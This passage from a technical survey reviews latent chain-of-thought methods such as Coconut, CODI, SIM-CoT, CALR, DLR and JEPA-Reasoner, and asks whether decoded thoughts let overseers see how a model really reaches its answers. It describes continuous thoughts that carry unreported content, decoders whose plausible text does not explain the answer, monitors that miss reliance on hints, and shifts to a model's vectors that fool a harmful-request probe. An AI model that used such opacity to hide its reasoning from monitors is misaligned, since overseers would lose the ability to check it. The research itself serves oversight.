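| Thoughts from another problem | 42 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Same fixed thoughts every time | 43 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Question hidden when answering | 2 | 1 | 61.9 |

RoT is just as accurate with thoughts from an unrelated problem, and 98% of its answers stay the same, even though the first three rows suggest that it reasons in the vectors. If it had got the number 1200 from its thoughts about John's books, replacing them with thoughts about Walt's walk should have made its answer wrong. RoT needs vectors like those in its training, but they don't have to contain anything about the problem at hand. Wei and colleagues describe them as interchangeable control signals.

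The size of the drop supports this reading. In the same paper, a model trained to answer GSM8K problems directly, without thoughts, scored 26.2%. If deleting the vectors had only removed RoT's reasoning, we would expect a similar score. The score of 1% suggests that deleting them also stopped the model from answering properly.

RoT may still use those positions to calculate. The swap replaces the vectors that enter the stack, but the layers above can still attend to the question. DeepSeek V3 did sums in much the same way while processing a row of dots. But decoding the vectors themselves would reveal nothing about the calculation.

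Wei and colleagues tried to decode them with the part of DeepSeek-OCR2, an image-reading model, that turns visual features into text. They counted how many arithmetic steps from the reference solution appeared in the decoded text with the right operands and operation. For RoT, they recovered 1% of the steps, and the same text matched another problem's solution equally well. They didn't train this decoder on RoT's vectors, so it could have missed content stored in another form. But the swap test, which doesn't depend on a decoder, supports the same conclusion.

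DLR-SFT has the opposite fault. The decoder recovered 53% of the steps from its thoughts, against 13% when Wei and colleagues compared the text with another problem's solution. Yet the system scored about the same whatever they did to the thoughts, and almost nothing when they hid the question. It stores many of the right steps and then answers from the question without them. An overseer would find the decoded text plausible and often correct, but editing it would change nothing. (This was Wei and colleagues' own reproduction of a competing system, and with 300 problems a gap of one or two points is well within chance.)

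Attention and gradients would not have shown whether the models used the content of their thoughts. A gradient measures how strongly a tiny change to an input affects the model's score for the correct answer. By that measure, RoT was more sensitive to its thoughts, relative to the question, than either of the other systems, even though it could use thoughts from any problem.

Wei and colleagues trace both faults to the training objective, which has roughly this form:

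loss = −log p(answer | question, thoughts) + λ × (mismatch between thoughts and written solution)

The model can reduce the first term by working from the question and the second by storing the solution in its thoughts, so neither term requires the answer to come from the thoughts. Latent reasoners for images show a similar pattern. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy when its latent thoughts were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative substitute.

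### Making the answer depend on the thoughts

CALR's training closes this loophole. A separate reader has to produce the answer from the thoughts without seeing the question, and the DeepSeek-OCR2 decoder has to recover the written solution from the same vectors. The version in the table can see the question when it answers, but training sometimes hid it. Replacing its thoughts with those from other problems ruins its accuracy, whereas hiding the question lowers it by only 2.4 points. The decoder recovers 74% of the steps, compared with 7% when the reference solution comes from another problem.

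CALR produces 32 thoughts in four blocks of eight, and each block can draw on the ones before it. This allowed Wei and colleagues to edit a single step, with a specific prediction about the result. In terms of John's problem, the procedure would be:

1. Find a second problem with the same final answer, 60, but a different first result, such as 5 × 200 = 1000 and then 1000 − 940 = 60.
2. When the model has produced its second block of thoughts for John, feed it the second problem's block instead.
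3. Let it generate the third and fourth blocks from there.
4. Give a reader that can't see the question John's original first two blocks and the new third and fourth.

If the model continues from the substituted number, the answer should be 1000/20 = 50, which is wrong for both problems. On two sets of 120 problems, the reader gave the predicted answer 75% and 80% of the time. When the researchers put the foreign block directly into the reader's input and left the later blocks unchanged, it gave that answer only 0.8% of the time. So the substituted number affected the answer through the thoughts the model generated afterwards. Substituting blocks from problems with the same first result but a different final answer usually didn't change the original answer.

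This result is much better evidence of reasoning than a fall in accuracy, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the predicted number so often. But it gives an overseer only a limited guarantee. Wei and colleagues chose problems that suited the test, and they swapped blocks of eight vectors, which could hold more information than the decoder prints. About a quarter of the reference steps don't appear in the decoded text. CALR was also less accurate than the same base model writing out its steps in about 127 tokens, scoring 63.8% against 81.2% on the full GSM8K test.

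### Similar results, opposite conclusions

Two studies of larger models reached opposite conclusions about continuous thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Coconut's method, using five thoughts. For comparison, they also trained the same models to write out their reasoning.

They began with small, targeted changes. Using a probe trained to tell harmful requests from safe ones, they looked for the smallest shift that would make the probe classify a vector as safe. In symbols, they minimised |ε| subject to P(e + εv) ≤ P_0, where e is the vector, v is a unit vector in the direction of the shift, P is the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful, and P_0 is a low threshold. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model's response changed as intended. Shifting the vectors of written reasoning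 succeeded 50% of the time for LLaMA 3 8B and 58% for LLaMA 2 7B, while shifting Coconut's thoughts succeeded 5% and 0% of the time. The gap was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 12% against 10%. On a second task, giving the model a different personality, shifts to the written reasoning worked for all four models, while shifts to the thoughts had little effect on any of them.

The swap test is more relevant to reasoning. Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the swap, then the share of answers that changed.

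| Model | Written reasoning swapped | Coconut's thoughts swapped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4%, 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0%, 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3%, 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6%, 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3%, 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9%, 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7%, 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0%, 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the model answers without using them. The table fits that conclusion, but the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, not on exam questions, so their training did little to make the thoughts useful for biology or law. ProntoQA is also poorly suited to teaching a model to depend on continuous thoughts, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut usually gave the same answers to its puzzles without them. The result is fair evidence about a model working outside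 its training, but weak evidence about one trained on arithmetic.

They also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. After they trained LLaMA 3 8B on exam questions where C was correct about 75% of the time, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with 30% after balanced training. They don't report the same test on a model trained only to write its reasoning, which might also have favored C.

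Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, take the favourable view. They studied Coconut and CODI on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, with six thoughts each. They first claim that a linear map, a single matrix multiplication, can recover written reasoning steps from the thoughts. They trained the map on 1,000 GSM8K problems. For each written step, they averaged the thoughts that seemed to correspond to it and trained the map to predict, from that average, the model's hidden state at the end of the step when it reads the step as text. They scored the predictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The map raised the similarity by 0.61 compared with using the thoughts unchanged.

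The map therefore produces another vector rather than a sentence. Because both vectors come from the same question, some of their similarity may reflect the question rather than the step. A map that always predicted the average state might also do fairly well, but Chang and colleagues don't report that baseline. They also applied the logit lens, whose top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

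Their interventions bear more directly on whether the model uses the thoughts:

| Change | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Swap in another problem's thoughts | 2.5% |
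| Swap in another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are meaningful and steerable. Yet nearly nine in ten answers survived the removal of every thought, and swapping all the thoughts changed one answer in forty. Zhang and colleagues report similar figures, and the two teams differ mainly in how they interpret them.

The case for steering depends on the edits, which do show that the model responds to the vectors. The strongest edit multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 2.8. But the researchers moved the thought in a direction they had calculated would have that effect. The same method would probably work on any vector the model attends to, including one that normally carries no information. The edit therefore shows that information in the thought could affect the answer, but not that the model ordinarily puts a reasoning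 step there.

Chang and colleagues also argue that a swap transfers a plan, because the model moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. They don't define this measure precisely. If it counts any rise in that answer's probability, an irrelevant disturbance would cause a rise about half the time.

### Which steps affect which

Li and colleagues made smaller changes to Coconut and CODI, testing versions of each built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B. For each problem, they disabled one of the six thoughts by setting it to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and checked whether the answer changed.

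On GSM8K, zeroing a single thought flipped 10% to 20% of answers, or even more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly flipped fewer than 10%. The thoughts that mattered most were often those in the middle. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and answers flipped less often in the stronger base models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may be unnatural inputs, but when they tried other replacements on one CODI model, including the average thought, the same steps mattered most.

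A model might use a thought's content even if that thought has a low flip rate. If CODI keeps copies of its numbers at neighbouring positions, as neverix's notes suggest, zeroing one position might leave a usable copy in the other, and a test that changes one thought at a time wouldn't detect that the model uses those numbers.

To map how the steps affect one another, Li and colleagues zeroed step t, stopped the model at a later step s, and measured how much its probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of token v before and after step t is zeroed. The divergence is zero when the probabilities don't change. If zeroing the step changed the probability of "60" from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of "50" from 0.2 to 0.6, the divergence would be 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3), or about 0.33.

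In written reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence ran between neighbouring steps, so the steps formed roughly a chain. Latent reasoning had many more direct effects between distant steps. In Coconut, early thoughts often had their strongest effect directly on the last one. Even if a decoder translated all six thoughts correctly, a reader who assumed that each thought led to the next could misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

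The most favourable result for an existing latent reasoner comes from a swap on a simpler task. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* uses chains of calculations where the final answer depends on an intermediate value and a last input. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate values, then copied the model's internal state at one position from the first problem into the second. The model gave the first problem's answer 90.1% of the time when the state was copied at the marker that opens the latent mode, 80.1% at the first thought, 71.5% at the second, and 0.5% by the fifth. The model therefore uses the intermediate value on this task, but only early on. A decoder that still read that value from the sixth thought would be reading something that no longer affected the answer.

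### What explains the disagreement

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues got more flips on arithmetic than on everyday questions using the same methods, and the near-perfect swaps came from a task where the model can't get the answer without the intermediate value. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) also found that the need for latent thoughts varied by task. On arithmetic, removing them caused major drops in most of its models, although one improved. Stronger models can probably solve more of these problems in the ordinary pass through their layers. That would explain why Li and colleagues saw fewer flips in stronger models and why Chang and colleagues' models lost so little when every thought was removed.

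Training is the likeliest reason that CALR's answers depend on the content of its thoughts and RoT's don't. CALR learned to answer from its thoughts with the question hidden, while RoT could always use the question. The task and the use of continuous vectors can't explain the difference, because both systems solved the same GSM8K problems and both use 32 continuous vectors. Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments supports the training explanation. They compared CALR with a version trained to produce all its thoughts at once, and made both generate their thoughts in four blocks. Replacing earlier blocks with another problem's while the model was still thinking lowered CALR's accuracy by 18.4 points. It made no difference to the other version, which had access to the earlier blocks but hadn't learned to build on them.

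Much of the remaining difference between results comes from the choice of test. RoT passes a deletion test but fails a swap test. Chang and colleagues' models appear steerable when an edit is designed to change the answer, but a swap seems to have little effect. For an overseer, the most useful of these tests is a prediction like the one for CALR, because it checks whether changing a particular step changes the answer in the way that step implies. None of these studies applied it to the thoughts an overseer would most want to check, such as a decision to skip a test or follow a user's hint.

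Averages can also hide differences between problems. If removing the thoughts changes one answer in ten, the model may barely use them on any problem, or it may rely on them completely for the hardest tenth. Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity suggests that a model most needs intermediate steps on hard problems, and school arithmetic includes few problems that are hard for an 8-billion-parameter model.

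## SIM-CoT: training a decoder together with the reasoner

CODI's training didn't require its thoughts to be readable, and the logit lens recovers only fragments of them. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from CALR, trains a decoder alongside the reasoner, so each continuous thought has to contain enough information for the decoder to write one step of a solution. The main aim was to improve accuracy, and the readable text is a by-product.

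SIM-CoT started from a problem with Coconut. Coconut's GPT-2 version became more accurate as it was given more thoughts, up to four, but training with five sometimes collapsed. In the collapsed run, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, below the 19.1% scored by a model that answers directly. The thoughts in that run were nearly identical. The average distance between two of them was 4.21, compared with 28.34 in a five-thought run that worked. Under the logit lens, the collapsed run's thoughts decoded mostly to numbers, with hardly any operators such as + or −.

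Wei and colleagues conclude that training needed to guide what each thought should contain. The missing operators are weak evidence for this, because CODI works well even though its readable thoughts contain only numbers. The shrinking distances are more convincing, since five nearly identical vectors can't easily hold different steps.

### A written step for every thought

In John's problem, the written solution has two steps, 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200/20 = 60. One round of training would go like this:

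1. The reasoner reads the question and produces z_1 and z_2, as in Coconut.
2. The decoder, a second language model with the same architecture, receives z_1 in the place where its first token would go. It has to write "3 × 400 = 1200", without seeing the question or any other thought.
3. The decoder starts afresh with z_2 and has to write "1200/20 = 60".
4. The reasoner writes its answer after the thoughts, as usual.

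The loss for the decoded steps is

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_(k,t) | z_k, y_(k,<t))

Here y_(k,t) is token t of written step k, and y_(k,<t) are the correct tokens before it. The total loss is λ_step·L_step + λ_ans·L_ans, where L_ans is the same kind of loss for the reasoner's prediction of the answer, and λ_step and λ_ans are weights.

Suppose the decoder gives the five tokens of "3 × 400 = 1200" probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8, 0.99 and 0.9. The loss for that step is minus the natural logarithm of their product, or about 0.50. If z_1 contained nothing about 400, the decoder might give that token a probability of only 0.01, and that token alone would contribute 4.6 to the loss.

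Training works backwards from this number to calculate what change in z_1 would have made "400" more likely, then adjusts the reasoner to move z_1 in that direction. Because the reasoner computes z_2 partly from z_1, mistakes in the second step also change the first thought. Each thought gets its own training signal, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment with answer-only training, nearly all of the signal went to the first step.

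The decoder's text never goes back into the reasoner, so a developer can delete the decoder after training without changing the thoughts or answers. Inference then takes the same compute as plain Coconut. The developer can also keep the decoder and run it on saved thoughts when someone wants to read them. The text is a translation of the thoughts rather than a checkpoint, so it doesn't change the model's opaque depth.

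### Accuracy and stability

SIM-CoT is added to an existing latent reasoner, so Wei and colleagues tested it on Coconut and CODI. They trained all the models on GSM8k-Aug, a set of about 385,000 school mathematics problems that GPT-4 helped to generate, with solutions reduced to equations. The table gives percentage accuracy on the GSM8k-Aug test problems.

| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
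|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5 | – | – | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | – | – | 61.1 | 64.1 |

Adding SIM-CoT to Coconut produces large gains. On GPT-2, the combination beats written reasoning while using about 12 tokens and thoughts per problem instead of 28. It also stayed stable as the number of thoughts grew to eight, each occupying two positions in the sequence. The thoughts stayed far apart, with an average distance of 32.81 in the five-thought version.

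The gains over CODI are smaller and less certain. On GPT-2, the improvement of 0.6 points is about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and SIM-CoT's score is below the 43.7% that Shen and colleagues reported for CODI alone. Ferreira and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter models that the two teams released, and got 55.5% for CODI and 56.1% for SIM-CoT. Much of the 3.4-point gain in the table may therefore come from a weak reproduction of CODI. At 8 billion parameters, SIM-CoT is still 7.6 points behind written reasoning on these problems. It beats written reasoning on three other sets of arithmetic problems that it wasn't trained on, averaging 65.2% against 62.6%, but CODI alone does too, with 64.4%.

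These results show that supervising each step can help a latent reasoner, especially one as unstable as Coconut. They don't measure whether the decoded text is right, because the decoder isn't used to produce the answer.

### What the decoder prints

In a problem about a crop of 120 watermelons, the decoder turned four thoughts into 0.3 × 120 = 36, then 120 − 36 = 84, then ¾ × 84 = 63, and finally 84 − 63 = 21, which is the correct answer. This is much easier to follow than the output of the logit lens because each thought yields a whole equation, so the reader doesn't have to guess which numbers the model combined or how.

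Wei and colleagues give several examples like this one but don't report how often the decoded steps are correct. Their published figures also omit the thoughts the model produces after it reaches the answer, which decode to repetitions of the final result.

Ferreira and colleagues, however, report cases where SIM-CoT's decoded steps do not lead to its answer. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, with 198 going to District A, 209 to District C and the remaining 193 to District B. SIM-CoT correctly answered 193, but its first two thoughts decoded to "1980 − 198 = 1710" and "198 + 100 = 278". Both equations are false, and neither helps solve the problem. In another problem, about tea at a party, the first two decoded steps were right, but the remaining four did not lead to anything close to the model's answer.

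These examples are a harsh test, because the prompts included the correct answer as a hint and the researchers had further trained the models to rely on such hints. The model may have copied 193 from the prompt and done little useful reasoning. An overseer would still have received six well-formed equations, with no warning that they didn't explain the answer.

The decoder failed more completely on everyday multiple-choice questions. Ferreira and colleagues trained a version of SIM-CoT on ECQA, which provides human-written facts supporting each correct answer. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model chose Fort Knox, but its first three thoughts decoded to "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The same sentence appeared for a question about buying fish and another about snakes on a mountain. Monitors that read the decoder's text were no better at detecting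 reliance on a hint.

The decoder had evidently learned the style of ECQA facts and fell back on a stock sentence when a thought contained too little information. There may be too little training data, since ECQA has about 7,600 training examples, or the reasoner may hardly need its thoughts for such questions. A model trained to answer ECQA directly scored 68.3%, compared with 64.4% for SIM-CoT. The stock sentence is easy to spot because it is absurd, but on arithmetic, where most solutions look alike, a fallback could be mistaken for a real step.

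### Thoughts from a fixed set of codes

Another way to make thoughts readable is to limit the forms they can take. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), in which the model reasons in a private vocabulary of 10,000 codes. The lead author also led the study of steering in Coconut and CODI.

To build the vocabulary, they turn about a million written solutions into images and run them through DeepSeek-OCR2's encoder. They replace each resulting vector h with the nearest code, the c_k that minimises ‖h + ε − c_k‖, where ε is a little random noise that helps spread use across the codes. A decoder learns to rebuild the written solution from the sequence of codes. The language model then learns to produce these codes after a question, one at a time, just as it produces words.

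In DLR, the decoder keeps learning to read the language model's codes while the model learns from worked examples. A stop-gradient prevents the decoder's errors from changing the model, whereas in SIM-CoT those errors shape the thoughts. DLR's decoder regains some influence in a final stage of reinforcement learning, where a second language model receives the question and the decoded text, and the reasoner gets a bonus if this evaluator reaches the right answer. The bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug from 59.6% to 63.3%. Because the evaluator also receives the question, the reasoner may sometimes get the bonus for text that contributed nothing to the answer.

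DLR used about 6.5 codes per problem. When the same base model reasoned in words, it wrote about 127 tokens and scored 81.2%. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 54.0% with about 30 codes, while written reasoning scored 69.4% with about 311 tokens.

The codes have a clear advantage for an overseer because they leave much less room for unreported content than a continuous vector does. A choice among 10,000 codes carries at most log2(10,000) bits, or about 13.3, so 6.5 codes can carry no more than about 86 bits, roughly the maximum for five ordinary tokens. But people can't read the codes directly, so an overseer still depends on the decoder.

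Chang and colleagues acknowledge the decoder's mistakes. It turned Eliza into Ethan, metres into miles, and Tom into Sarah halfway through a solution. In a problem where two people shared 90 slices of pizza, it correctly divided 90 by 2 but wrote that there were 45 people at the party. On a competition problem it reached the right result, but repeated itself and ended in a fragment. They consider such errors inconsequential because the mathematics is still correct. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but an overseer may care a great deal about who did what, and the decoder could presumably also confuse the user with the developer.

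The decoded text doesn't always preserve the mathematics, either. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The decoded text multiplied $90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplied that by 12. The model still gave the correct answer of one year. Chang and colleagues attribute these numbers to noise in the reconstruction, and conclude from their examples that the codes reliably carry the calculation. But this example is equally consistent with the model reaching its answer some other way.

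The CALR study's swap test supports that second reading for DLR-SFT, the study's own reproduction of DLR before the reinforcement-learning stage. The finished system may be different. When Chang and colleagues forced it to stop after four codes, its average accuracy on four sets of problems fell by 12.4 points. But stopping early deletes the later codes, so the drop doesn't show that the model used what they contained.

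### A separate module that writes

*JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2026) separates reasoning from writing. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a kind of model that learns to predict representations of data instead of the data itself. The Reasoner produces a whole chain of vectors before any text appears, and a smaller model called the Talker then turns the chain into words.

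The Reasoner learns by predicting a vector for the next piece of text. Its loss is 4 × (1 − cos(h_pred, h_target)), which is zero when the predicted vector points in the same direction as the target. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the model's token embeddings. After training the Reasoner, Liu and colleagues freeze it and train the Talker to recover the original text from its vectors.

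The words never return to the Reasoner, so a badly chosen word can't disrupt the reasoning, and editing the words can't correct it. Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, the Talker also writes the answer, so misreading the vectors lowers the system's accuracy, which gives developers a reason to fix such errors. The system has 0.9 billion parameters in total and scored 51.9% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. A standard model trained on the same data scored 20.8%, an unusually large gap for a change of architecture.

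Liu and colleagues ran two tests of whether the Talker merely reads the vectors. In the first, a small Reasoner had to find the route from the root of a branching tree to a given leaf. The Talker received only the vectors for the route, without the tree or the target, so it could not have solved the puzzle itself. The system still printed the exact route 99.87% of the time, which is strong evidence that the vectors contained the route.

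The same vectors also tended to lie between the embeddings of two sibling nodes, and the correct node contributed more than its sibling 99.89% of the time. The Talker printed only one node, so the text didn't show that the vector also represented the other as a possibility.

The second test used ordinary prose. The researchers gave the Talker the first ten tokens of a sentence about Francis Bacon and the Reasoner's vectors for a sentence about Jean-Paul Sartre. The Talker's output soon switched to Sartre. When they replaced the vectors with random noise, the output became incoherent. Both results suggest that the Talker follows the vectors rather than its own predictions, but they come from two sentences in the training data, and neither involved solving a problem.

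JEPA-Reasoner's vectors are also easier to translate than SIM-CoT's. In a test on an artificial grammar, the Reasoner generated eight vectors for eight tokens, so each vector had a natural counterpart in the text, whereas each SIM-CoT thought has to represent an entire step.

### When the decoder supplies the step

SIM-CoT's step loss falls whenever the decoded text matches the reference solution, no matter where the content came from. Hiding the question from the decoder removes one source, but a thought can still carry the question's numbers, and the decoder could then do the arithmetic itself.

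In training, the decoder sees the correct start of each step before predicting the rest. When it predicts 1200, it has already seen "3 × 400 =" and can finish the equation without z_1. The loss therefore does little to make z_1 contain the product. The second step is a better test, because the decoder starts afresh and has to write 1200 as its first number. Even then, z_2 might contain just 3, 400 and 20, and the decoder might do the multiplication itself. The overseer would see the same two equations and credit the reasoner with a calculation that only the decoder had done.

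A thought can also contain a correct step that the reasoner does not use. The CALR study attributed this fault in other systems to a two-part loss, and SIM-CoT's loss has the same form.

Several controls would help to separate these possibilities:

| Control | What it would expose | SIM-CoT | DLR | JEPA-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the question from the decoder | Steps worked out from the question | Built in | Built in | Yes, in the tree puzzle |
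| Score the text against another problem's solution | Stock text that fits many problems | No | Yes, in the CALR study | No |
| Swap in another problem's thoughts | Thoughts that have no effect on the output | No | Yes, in the CALR study | Yes, with two sentences |
| Put a wrong number into a thought | A decoder that corrects the reasoner's mistakes | No | No | No |

To test whether SIM-CoT's reasoner uses its thoughts, researchers would have to swap them between problems before the reasoner answers. The decoder reads one thought and nothing else, so its text will always follow that thought, even if the thought is moved to another problem. Comparing the decoder's text with the solutions after a swap would therefore measure only how often the text for one problem happens to match the solution to another.

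The most informative control for an overseer would be to put a wrong number into a thought. Suppose researchers altered z_1 so that the reasoner went on as if three books had 1000 pages, and it answered 50. A faithful decoder should print 1000 at some point. If it printed "3 × 400 = 1200" instead, it would hide the reasoner's mistake. This is a concern because the decoder is trained on reference solutions that are meant to be correct. It printed false equations in the newspaper problem, so it doesn't always correct arithmetic, but it's unclear from those equations whether the reasoner or the decoder made the mistakes.

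A weaker decoder would also help, because if a very small one could still read 1200 from a thought, the number would probably be there in nearly finished form. Wei and colleagues tried larger decoders instead, pairing a 1-billion-parameter reasoner with decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The reasoner's accuracy fell to 50.4% and 50.0%, below the 52.7% it reached with no decoder. They suggest that the larger decoders represent information differently from the reasoner, which makes training harder. They don't report whether the larger decoders wrote better text.

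### Reasoning that nobody has written down

SIM-CoT needs a written solution for every training problem, divided into steps that can be matched to the model's latent thoughts. School mathematics suits this method because GPT-4 can produce such solutions in bulk, and most solutions in GSM8k-Aug have two to four steps. Many other tasks have no comparable dataset, and the results on ECQA suggest what can happen when there are few examples and the steps are loosely defined.

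The decoder learns to express thoughts as the kinds of steps that appear in its training data, so a larger set of solutions wouldn't remove the limit. If a model kept several paths open in one vector, as Hao and colleagues believe Coconut does, a decoder trained on single equations would probably print only one of them. If the model found a method that no person had used, the decoder would have no example of how to describe it. It would also have no example of a decision to follow a user's hint, because worked solutions don't include steps like "the user thinks it's 60, so I'll say 60".

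The step loss also sets only a minimum for what a thought contains. A short equation takes up little of a vector's capacity, and the loss does not penalize the reasoner for storing other information in the rest, as long as the decoder can still recover the equation.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it can reward reasoning that differs from any written solution. Wei and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work. DLR uses it but keeps the decoder fixed while the reasoner keeps changing, so the reasoner could start using codes in ways the decoder never learned. The evaluator's bonus discourages this by favouring codes whose translation leads to the right answer, but such a translation may not describe how the reasoner got there.

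## Making the model write its state down at intervals

With a text checkpoint, the later reasoning starts from the text, unlike in SIM-CoT, where the decoded text is never fed back to the reasoner. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) built a small model that can reason with or without checkpoints, so their drawbacks can be measured fairly directly.

### One vector per sentence

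The system has three parts, all made from GPT-2. An encoder turns text into a vector. A latent model takes the question and the vectors for the steps so far and predicts the vector for the next step. A decoder turns a vector into a sentence.

Hwang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder first, and tried two kinds of vector. For a semantic vector, the encoder reads one step and the decoder must reproduce it. The decoder restored at least 98.5% of unseen steps word for word, so one vector can hold a short sentence. For a contextual vector, the encoder reads the question and all the steps so far, and the decoder must write the next step. A variant, called "aligned" below, also pulls each contextual vector towards the semantic vector of the step it predicts.

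The latent model then learns from the loss L_CE + λ·L_InfoNCE, where λ is a weight. The first part is

L_CE = −Σ_t log p(s_(t+1) | ĥ_(t+1))

Here ĥ_(t+1) is the predicted vector, s_(t+1) is the next sentence of the reference solution, and p is the probability the frozen decoder gives that sentence. Hwang and colleagues decided against minimising the distance between the predicted vector and the correct one, because a problem can have several good next steps. In John's problem, a solver could start with 3 × 400 = 1200 pages or with 400/20 = 20 days per book. A model trained to minimise distance would tend to predict a vector halfway between the vectors for these two steps, which might decode to neither.

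L_InfoNCE trains the model to make the predicted vector more similar to the correct vector than to others in the same training batch. The loss for each step is −log(e^(sim_correct/τ) / Σ_j e^(sim_j/τ)), where sim is a similarity score and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes the correct vector from incorrect vectors that are close to it. For example, if the similarities are 0.9 for the correct vector and 0.5 and 0.1 for two others, and τ is 0.2, the fraction is 90.0/(90.0 + 12.2 + 1.6), or about 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14.

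Once trained, the model can run in two modes:

- In the discretised mode, the decoder writes out the predicted sentence, and the encoder reads that text to make the next input. In symbols, h_(t+1) = E(D(ĥ_(t+1))), where D is the decoder and E the encoder.
- In the continuous mode, the predicted vector goes straight back in, so h_(t+1) = ĥ_(t+1). The decoder is needed only for the answer.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. In the discretised mode, information passes through the encoder, the latent model and the decoder between sentences, for a total of about 36 layers. In the continuous mode, a nine-step solution takes nine passes through the latent model and one through the decoder, for a total of about 120 layers.

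### What the text costs

Hwang and colleagues tested both modes on ProsQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model rearranges seven blocks. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy in the discretised mode, then in the continuous mode.

| Vectors | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 91.4, 92.6 | 35.2, 37.0 | 39.0, 37.4 | 70.0, 70.5 |
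| Contextual, aligned | 79.8, 81.6 | 40.3, 35.5 | 37.1, 38.3 | 76.3, 80.8 |
| Semantic | 83.6, 86.0 | 28.5, 27.5 | 38.9, 29.6 | 32.9, 30.8 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 83.8, 85.4 | 34.9, 33.6 | 40.3, 29.3 | 67.1, 52.4 |
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |

With contextual vectors, going through text lowers accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by at most 4.5 points, and raises it by 4.8 points in one of the other two. These differences are small for test sets of a few hundred problems (380 for Blocksworld), especially since Hwang and colleagues report each model's best test score across its saved versions. So a checkpoint after every sentence reduces accuracy only slightly here, if at all.

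In the bottom row of vectors, text helps a great deal on GSM8K and Blocksworld, probably because the model outputs one kind of vector but takes another as input, and decoding and re-encoding converts between them. The gain shows that text is useful for this conversion in that design, but not that checkpoints improve reasoning in general.

The larger drawback is the extra computation. The next table shows billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per problem. The continuous figures are for the aligned version.

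| Task | Steps × tokens per step | Written reasoning | Continuous | Discretised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5.6 × 10.8 | 25.89 | 9.96 | not reported |
| ProsQA | 3.8 × 9.5 | 100.99 | 70.19 | not reported |
| GSM8K | 4.3 × 6.1 | 21.45 | 12.68 | not reported |
| Blocksworld | 9.1 × 8.0 | 58.69 | 28.57 | 52.26 |

On Blocksworld, checkpoints increase the compute used by latent reasoning by 83%, leaving it only 11% below that of written reasoning. Hwang and colleagues' formulas suggest that the comparison is less favourable on shorter tasks. With R steps of L tokens each, attention compute grows as L²R² for written reasoning, L²R + R² for the discretised mode and R² for the continuous mode, so the discretised mode saves attention compute when solutions are long. But it processes each token of text twice, once to write it and once to read it, and a contextual encoder also rereads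 the earlier steps. On GSM8K, where a whole solution has about 26 tokens, there is little attention compute to save, and the discretised mode may well use more compute overall than written reasoning.

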